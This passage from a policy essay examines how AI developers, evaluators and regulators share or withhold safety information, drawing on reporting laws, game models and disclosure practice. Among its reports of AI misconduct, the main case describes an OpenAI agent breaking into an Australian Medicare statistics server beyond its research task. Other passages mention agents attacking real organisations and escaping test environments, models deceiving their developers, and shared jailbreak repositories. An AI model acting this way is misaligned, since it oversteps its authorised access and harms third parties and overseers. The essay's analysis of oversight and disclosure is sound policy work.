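Both evaluators may explain publicly how removals affect their reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the arrangement. The right helps with the problem of silence because readers learn that something is missing, even if they don't learn what.

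OpenAI's other arrangements are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. METR can set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

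Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

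Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The terms support this conclusion, because an employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary access to the company. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent evaluation, but did not mention Altman's pledge. However, Altman never defined "employee-like", and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the company can still say it is keeping its word.

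Staff may also be reluctant to speak. By October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but even if it is right, other employees may become more cautious about talking to evaluators.

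Generous access doesn't ensure that outsiders can check the results. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that the work was separate from the pledge and began well before it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and according to the study, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says that publishing this evidence could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. Concern about leakage again kept rivals from seeing the evidence most useful for checking METR's conclusions.

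METR was still free to disagree with Anthropic, its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Embedded evaluators could make withholding easier to notice, but only if they look for warnings that a company should have passed on and are free to tell somebody. METR's remit at Anthropic includes incidents, so it might find a withheld warning. The assessments at OpenAI concentrate on how models behave and how well the company monitors them, so an assessor could complete one without asking what OpenAI had told its rivals.

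## Why firms hold back from regulators, and what reporting rules change

If a company withholds information from a rival, the rival may do the same. A regulator has little information of its own to withhold, but it can fine the company, restrict its products or refer it to prosecutors. It also knows less than the company about any incident, and often doesn't know that one happened. A company that reports an incident gives the regulator evidence that could be used to punish it, when it might have faced no consequences if it had stayed silent.

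### When a firm reports

Let c be everything that reporting an incident costs a firm, including staff time, lost customers and any fine for the incident itself. Let q be the chance that the regulator would find out anyway, and F everything the firm would lose if the regulator caught it concealing the incident. A firm that cares only about these costs reports when:

c < qF

Suppose reporting an incident costs a firm 4, including a fine of 2. If the firm stays silent, the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out anyway, in which case the firm loses 30. Silence has an expected cost of 3, which is less than 4, so the firm doesn't report. Any of three changes would lead it to report.

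| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the firm report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | No |
| A safe harbour waives the fine for firms that report | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| The chance of discovery rises to 20% | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| The loss from being caught rises to 50 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to penalise those who report under set conditions. It protects a firm only from penalties that the government controls, so a firm that reports may still lose customers. A safe harbour also weakens the deterrent against careless work, since a firm that has an accident can escape the fine by reporting it.

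Harsher fines for incidents can make firms less willing to report them. If reporting an incident costs a firm 4 and concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, the firm will stay silent unless being caught would cost it more than 40. The penalty for concealment therefore has to exceed 36, on top of the 4 the firm would have paid anyway. If the fine for the incident rises by 1, the concealment penalty has to rise by 9 to keep the firm reporting.

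If the reporting duty covers only incidents a firm has discovered, the firm can also escape it by not searching its records.

A regulator may promise leniency to encourage firms to report incidents, then prefer to punish them once it has their reports. Firms that expect this will say nothing. A safe harbour in law is more believable than an official's promise because the official can't withdraw it.

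Australia's parliament passed a "limited use" obligation for cyber incidents in late 2024, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. It restricts what agencies can do with information from voluntary reports of significant incidents. Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill* explains that some organisations had been reluctant to cooperate fully for fear that regulators or the police would use what they said against them. The law firm Ashurst warned that the protections wouldn't necessarily prevent criminal investigations, so they reduce the legal risk but don't remove it.

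### Aviation's reports with immunity

American aviation has offered immunity for much longer. In December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 descended too early on the approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

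The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to receive the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it passes anything on. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

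The waiver and NASA's position between the pilot and the regulator both lower c. The programme has collected more than two million reports, so it has clearly persuaded people to come forward, but its effect on safety is harder to establish. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person, but over the preceding decades they had also gained better engines, flight simulators, crew training and systems that warn of high ground and other aircraft. No comparable country made all these improvements without the reports, so nobody can isolate the reports' effect.

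Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that government data already contained more than 15,000 cases since 2021 of airliners and helicopters coming close to each other there.

A safe harbour suits aviation better than AI development. A pilot is on the plane and has an obvious interest in preventing accidents, whereas an AI developer's mistakes may hurt people who have never dealt with it. The FAA's waiver also protects an individual's licence. A company deciding whether to report must consider how investors and customers will react, and it has no equivalent protection from them.

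### The reporting laws

Three sets of rules for frontier developers are in force or due to take effect. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
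|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Much the same as California's, since amendments in 2026 | Serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
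| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent dangers, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

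California exempts the reports from its public records law, and New York's amended act borrows heavily from California's act. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. These rules reduce the risk to firms from leaks, but none of the three regimes offers immunity like aviation's.

The American fines are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. Even if a firm were certain to be caught, a $1 million fine alone would persuade it to report only if reporting cost less than $1 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $600 million, or an expected fine of $60 million if the chance of discovery is 10%. In California and New York, the damage to a company's reputation from breaking the law will probably matter more than the fine.

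### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

The agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

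OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. OpenAI therefore apparently didn't know about the break-in for about 55 days, then knew for at least 29 days before emailing the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts".

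The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes the inbox as prone to hoaxes. Nobody at Services Australia dealt with the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it for nine days.

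The reporting condition doesn't predict this outcome if F includes only legal penalties. OpenAI reported the intrusion even though no law specifically required it to and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company would have suffered badly if somebody else had revealed another break-in, so F was probably large even without a legal duty. OpenAI may also have wanted the agency to repair the flaw. The case is better evidence that voluntary reporting is slow than that companies conceal incidents when the law lets them.

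A deadline could have shortened only the part of the delay that came after discovery. Counting from 12 August, the EU code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach would have ended on 17 August, and the fifteen-day limit in California's SB 53 on 27 August. But SB 53 wouldn't have applied, because nobody was hurt and the break-in doesn't seem to fit its other triggers. A report to California or Brussels also wouldn't have alerted Services Australia that its server needed repair. The agency needed a direct warning from OpenAI, and OpenAI needed a contact there who would read it promptly.

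OpenAI's own rules let it choose when to disclose incidents. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware notes that incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". The company has acknowledged that neither it nor the industry has a standard for such reports, according to SiliconANGLE.

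### Australia's response

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

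The plans would change every term in the reporting condition. A new regulator would test models independently, which could raise q, and could impose significant penalties, which could raise F. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report on time can expect some protection, which would lower c.

But the government is also considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. A company that reported an incident might then be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Unless the protection for prompt reporters also covers this offence, the offence could discourage both the reports the government wants and reviews like the one in which OpenAI found the Medicare incident.

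OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A company that already expects to report has good reason to want a mandate, because it would impose the same costs on competitors.

### Users, developers and regulators

Enforcement costs money, and an agency may neglect it, but the models so far have treated it as automatic. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which the regulator also has to choose. Developers comply with safety rules or break them, regulators enforce the rules or are lenient, and users decide whether to adopt the product.

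In one version, users can see the regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. The table shows the payoffs when users follow this policy, enforcement is cheap and unsafe AI is slightly harmful. The regulator benefits from adoption, for example through taxes on AI products that fund its work.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
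|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Lenient | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Breaks rules | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3, plus any reward for catching the developer |
| Breaks rules | Lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a regulator stops enforcing, it loses the users and its payoff drops from 3.5 to 0. If a developer breaks enforced rules, its payoff drops from 3.5 to 2.5. Adoption, compliance and enforcement together are therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if nobody adopts AI, complying lowers the developer's payoff and enforcing lowers the regulator's, so the absence of all three is also an equilibrium. Players who end up there are in a coordination failure in the strict sense.

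If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, the good equilibrium disappears. A regulator facing a compliant developer gets 4 by being lenient and 3.5 by enforcing, so it chooses leniency, and the developer can then save money by breaking the rules. Making users' trust conditional on what the regulator does also fails if enforcement is too expensive. When enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing against a compliant developer, even if users adopt the product, so it stops enforcing and users don't adopt.

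Buscemi and colleagues had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, each play the user, the developer and the regulator. In single games, conditional trust made GPT-4o more trusting and compliant, but it led Mistral Large to refuse adoption as the user, break rules as the developer and neglect enforcement as the regulator. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players fell and then recovered.

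These experiments test language models, so they are poor evidence of how officials or companies behave. Two models responded in opposite ways to the same payoffs, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the model. The payoffs are more informative because they show why users need to see whether a regulator does its job. Confidential incident reports make this harder. From 2027, California's law requires annual summaries without company names, which would let the public see that reports are arriving but reveal less about how officials deal with them.

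### Which firms to regulate

A safety rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety and performance first, the specialist then adds to both, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

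A simplified example with safety alone shows what can go wrong. Suppose each unit of safety brings each of two firms 2 in revenue, and a firm that adds n units pays n²/5. Without regulation, each firm adds 5 units, so the product has 10 units of safety and each firm earns 20 − 5 = 15.

Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 8 units. The product already has 10, but the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 8. The developer then earns 16 instead of 15, the specialist's profit falls to 3.2, and the product is less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule of this kind can lower safety in a broad class of games. Safety can also fall when weak rules cover both firms, but not when they cover only the developer.

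Stronger rules for both firms can make both better off. If each firm in the example added 10 units, each would earn 40 − 20 = 20. But neither will add 10 on its own, because a firm earns 25 by adding 5 while the other adds 10. The choice between 5 and 10 units is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. A regulator can solve it by requiring the developer to supply 10 units and the finished product to have 20. The rule acts as a commitment device because it lets the developer invest more without worrying that the specialist will do less.

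The model concerns safety standards and assumes that firms can't evade them, but it may still be relevant to reporting. If only deployers had to detect and report faults, a developer could spend less on finding them itself. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this by placing the duty on developers, but the deployers who see many of the failures have no such duty under either law.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

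Some government bodies gather information about AI models but have no power to punish developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These agreements gave the institute access to major models before and after release.

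A developer has less to fear from CAISI than from a regulator, and in return for sharing information it can learn about flaws in its own products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let an outsider take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI says it repaired them within one business day. The value of this information to its recipient, b, was large for OpenAI, which is probably why such agreements can work without penalties.

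The same exchange gives companies less reason to reveal problems that government testers can't help solve. A developer can also limit its cooperation if it dislikes how CAISI handles its information, so CAISI has to be careful about what it passes on.

### Why government institutes withhold from one another

Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) examines this problem for the British and American institutes and their counterparts in other countries. Companies might stop confiding in an institute that shared their secrets too widely. Leaks could also help hostile states or criminals. Even safety research can be risky to share, because others may learn how to make a model do something dangerous from a method for testing whether it can. Thurnherr proposes three categories.

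| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, test results once a model is on the market |
| Don't share with the whole network for now | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers |

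In the sharing game, the first category has a low c and a fairly high s. Common standards spare companies from conflicting demands and make it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest rules. For the third category, c includes any information that companies might stop giving the institute. Most other institutes have no frontier developers in their countries, so they can offer little similar information in return.

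An institute therefore withholds information from its foreign counterparts partly because companies are free to withhold it from the institute. Thurnherr notes that if governments could compel companies to share, institutes might have less need to keep them cooperative. Leaks would still be a risk, and for sensitive material Thurnherr suggests sharing with selected allies or leaving out details. An ally in Australia's position would have needed only the name of the website, the date and a description of the flaw, none of which would have revealed how OpenAI builds its models.

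## When sharing information does harm

The games so far have counted only the firms' own gains and losses, but sharing can also harm outsiders. In the sharing game with b = 5, s = 1 and c = 3, two firms that share each gain 3. If each piece of information also does 4 of damage to people outside the game, the firms gain 6 between them and everyone else loses 8. A law that solved the firms' prisoner's dilemma by making both share would then cause a net loss of 2. Sharing could harm outsiders by intensifying a race, helping attackers, spreading dangerous capabilities or sheltering collusion.

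### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

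A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is 2, the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much toward winning as abandoning every precaution.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. Safety levels can't go above 1.

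| What the teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster if e = 1, μ = 2 | If e = 0.5, μ = 1 | If e = 0.5, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | μ/(2e) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Own capability/(1 + e) | 33% | 56% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | Leader: its lead/e | 42% | 42% | 23% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it expects to win. Weak teams take more risks, but a weak team wins only if the other team is also weak.

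When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the laggard could overtake it with a level just under 0.1, and would prefer even that small chance of success to letting its rival win. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the laggard can't get ahead even by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

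Ignorance is the safest condition in the model, but the chance of disaster is still 50% when e and μ are both 1. Ignorance is also hard to arrange because developers now release products and publish test scores, so the practical choice is between the other two rows. Which of those is safer depends on enmity and on how much capability matters.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, with two states as the players, so the better performer is no longer certain to win. How much a lead helps depends on a number, m, called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

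They confirm that ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, but find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, where e is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, private knowledge becomes the safer of the two when m rises above about 6. Below that, a small lead is worth little, so two close rivals have less reason to cut their precautions. Above it, public knowledge that they are close leads both to take large risks.

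Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that America was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, correctly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Both cases show that a state's beliefs about a rival affect its pace, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because building faster doesn't always mean taking fewer precautions.

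Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes successive language models fairly well. If m is high for AI, leading developers with similar capabilities could make the race more dangerous by revealing exactly how close they are.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, agents from four developers attacked real organisations during tests, so carelessness by those who are behind matters too. When both states' precautions count equally and e is 0.9, the safety level that states choose without any information falls by 45%, unless it was already at its limit. It falls because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but receives only part of the benefit.

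### Why safety methods are different

Information about capability changes what a team believes about its position, whereas a safety method can reduce how much precautions set a team back. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If a shared method halved this penalty for both teams, they would compete exactly as if μ had doubled, because capability would matter twice as much relative to precautions.

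The last two columns of the table show that when e is 0.5 and μ rises from 1 to 2, the chance of disaster falls from 56% to 19% if the teams know only their own capabilities, and from 42% to 23% if they know both. These figures allow for teams using some of the saving to go faster. They apply when both teams get the method and it doesn't make either one more capable.

Some warnings contain both kinds of information. An account of how an agent escaped from its test environment helps other developers secure theirs, but may also reveal how capable the agent is. The developer can publish a description of the flaw in the environment and give the agent's other test results only to a government institute or an outside evaluator, which can assess the danger without telling rivals who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues note that complete secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreements, harder to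 achieve.

### Flaws that nobody has repaired yet

Both attackers and defenders can use a warning about a software flaw. If a company publishes the details before a fix exists, every user of the software is exposed. Even a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find out what changed. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that hadn't installed the update.

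Security researchers usually deal with this through coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker about a flaw privately, give it a deadline and publish the details afterwards. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a repair and another 30 for users to install it. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret forever and would have less reason to repair it.

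Whether to warn users before the repair is ready depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. Suppose 100 organisations use a product with a flaw that will take 30 days to repair. Ten of them are hospitals. A breach would do 20 units of damage at each hospital and 1 unit at each of the other organisations. If warned, all the hospitals and half of the others could protect themselves, for example by switching off a feature. Each organisation that receives the warning has a 1% chance of leaking it to attackers, who would then breach every organisation still exposed.

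| Who gets an early warning | Expected damage if attackers have a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw each day | If they have a 5% chance each day |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 228 |
| The ten hospitals | 20 | 73 |
| All 100 organisations | 31 | 41 |

Warning only the hospitals is best when attackers are unlikely to find the flaw, because warning everyone makes a leak much more likely. If attackers will probably find it anyway, secrecy achieves little and it is better to warn everyone. AI systems that help attackers find flaws therefore strengthen the case for early and wide warnings, as long as the recipients can act before the repair arrives.

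A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can block a jailbreak for all its users at once, so it can often publish the details soon afterwards. If the developer has released the model's weights, however, it can't repair the copies that other people have downloaded. Publishing the details may then be dangerous for as long as people use those copies.

### A central store of flaws

An organization that collects information about unrepaired flaws also becomes a target. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that an intruder had got into the restricted part of its bug database. The intruder had read reports of 53 severe vulnerabilities, ten of which were unrepaired at the time, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of them to attack Firefox users.

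The same concern arose over the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which requires makers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. While the law was being drafted, security experts objected that it would give governments a list of unpatched flaws that intruders could steal or intelligence agencies could use. The final act lets authorities delay passing on a report for good security reasons.

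A shared repository of jailbreaks, like the ones that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange, carries a similar risk, since a thief could get working attacks on several companies' models at once. A central body can often warn the right people without holding the attack itself, if it knows which product is affected, how serious the flaw is and whom to contact. The finder and the maker can keep the working attack between them, and the body can delete its record after the repair. The repository would then be much less useful to a thief, though researchers would also learn less from it.

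### Safety methods that also improve models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make a model both safer and more useful. A developer that shares such a method may help a rival build a better product. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap between safety tests and capability tests. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared it with the model's scores on safety tests. One of these safety tests, MT-Bench, measures how well a model's answers match human preferences. Its correlation with the capability score was 79%, while the average correlation between the capability tests was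 only 67.5%, so MT-Bench was measuring much the same thing as the capability tests. Many other safety tests also correlated highly with capability, but not all of them did.

The correlations between models' capabilities and their scores on some "safety" tests are good evidence that a higher score may only mean that a model is more capable. They are weaker evidence that sharing safety methods speeds up rivals, because they don't show that a particular safety method makes a model more capable. A filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, for example, might improve a safety score without making the model any more capable.

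Blomquist and colleagues list monitoring tools, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms among the work that developers can separate from capability. They list reliability improvements and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, among the work that is hard to separate. Methods for evaluating models appear on both lists, so knowing the research field isn't enough to decide whether sharing is safe.

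*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains why evaluations are difficult. A test for dangerous capabilities has to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques that do this may also improve its ordinary performance. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, improved their results on many tasks. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure progress.

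Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks for rival states: advancing AI everywhere, helping a rival catch up, exposing other secrets, and giving a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system. They judge that common protocols and verification methods carry less risk than shared infrastructure and evaluations. A protocol can set out what everyone already knows, and verification can often be limited to confirming a specific claim.

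In the 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI developers could similarly share a standard for protecting model weights while keeping the details of their own defences secret.

### Collusion and exclusion

Companies that meet to discuss safety can use the meetings to avoid competing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree not to offer stronger safeguards than one another.

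In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Fixing prices or dividing up customers is illegal whatever its effect, but courts generally judge an exchange of information between competitors by its effect on competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. Congress added a specific exemption for such sharing in 2015.

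A developer can therefore describe a jailbreak or an attacker's methods to its rivals with little antitrust risk, as long as it leaves out prices, customers and launch dates. The risk is less clear for safety information unrelated to cybersecurity, such as tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less guidance on such exchanges. An agreement to delay a model would be riskier still, because it would restrict what the companies sell.

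A group can also harm competition by keeping others out. The Associated Press, a cooperative through which newspapers share news, let its members obstruct applications from their local competitors. The Supreme Court rejected these rules in 1945. A forum of large AI developers might face a similar complaint if it withheld warnings that smaller rivals needed to compete safely. Publishing its membership criteria would help, though admitting more members would bring more leaks and free riding. The forum could also limit sensitive details to a few members and send outsiders a warning as soon as it is safe.

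### Matching information to an audience and a delay

These cases suggest that information should go first to the people who can use it to prevent harm. It should go to others once the protection they would gain outweighs the harm of helping attackers or speeding up a race. The table shows how this rule applies to different kinds of information.

| Information | First audience | When to tell others |
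|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired flaw | Whoever can repair it, and essential services that can protect themselves meanwhile | After the repair and a period to install it, or at once if attackers are already using the flaw |
| Signs of an attacker | Likely targets, within hours | When publication would no longer help the attacker to avoid detection |
| An incident | The affected organisation, immediately | Other developers as soon as they could check for the same problem, and the public after containment |
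| A dangerous capability | A government institute or independent evaluator | Rivals get advice on safeguards immediately, but comparisons of capability only if these are unlikely to intensify the race |
| A safety method that is separable from capability | Everyone | No delay |
| A safety method that also improves models | An evaluator, which can check the claimed benefits | When the safety benefit outweighs the help to rivals, with a fixed date for review |

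Companies could abuse the exceptions. A developer could keep a useful method to itself by claiming that it is too dangerous to share, and rivals would have no way to check. An independent evaluator should therefore see the withheld information and the reason for the delay, and the delay should expire unless the evaluator agrees to extend it. For ordinary software flaws, the 90-day deadline already prevents much of this abuse.

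A developer may also need to tell different parties different things about the same discovery. If its new model finds a serious flaw in hospital software, the software maker needs the technical details immediately, and the hospitals need to know how to protect themselves. A government institute needs to know how capable the model is. Rival developers need to know that their own models may soon be able to find such flaws, but not how the developer trained its model to do so.

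## How the information-sharing agreements work

An information-sharing agreement sets out in advance who will receive what information, so a company with a warning doesn't have to negotiate with each recipient. AI developers have taken most of their sharing methods from cybersecurity, where firms in the same sector have exchanged warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) since the late 1990s.

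### ISACs

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a private, non-profit body that collects reports of attacks and flaws from its members, analyses them and sends out warnings. Joining is voluntary. A presidential directive authorised ISACs in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015).

FS-ISAC, which serves the financial sector, offers membership in tiers. In 2015 the tiers ranged from a free one with limited benefits to a platinum one that cost $49,950 a year. Because benefits depend on the fee, a bank that reports nothing can still buy the best service. Liu, Zafar and Au argue in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013) that membership policies like this lead either to free riding or to no sharing at all. The food industry's ISAC closed because its members shared too little.

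The membership fee probably isn't the main reason firms don't join. The Congressional Research Service estimated that sharing, including ISAC membership, would probably cost a firm less than $100,000, while the average cybercrime incident in one survey cost $12.7 million. In New York State, 60% of large banking organisations belonged to FS-ISAC but only 25% of small ones, even though there was a free tier. Small banks may not have had the staff to act on the warnings. The council that represents ISACs told government auditors that firms can foresee the costs of sharing but often struggle to see the benefits.

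Some ISACs let members report anonymously. This reduces the leakage cost, because a rival that reads about a break-in doesn't know whose it was. But anonymity makes it harder for members to notice who never contributes, so it lowers q, the chance of detecting silence.

### Limits on passing information on

Security specialists commonly label what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, which Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes. It has four levels:

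- **Red:** only the named recipients may see the information.
- **Amber:** recipients may tell people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know.
- **Green:** recipients may tell a trusted community.
- **Clear:** anyone may see it.

The labels reduce the harm from leaks by limiting how many people hear a warning, but they have no legal force. A recipient that ignores a label mainly risks being left out of future warnings, so the protocol depends on the threat of ending cooperation.

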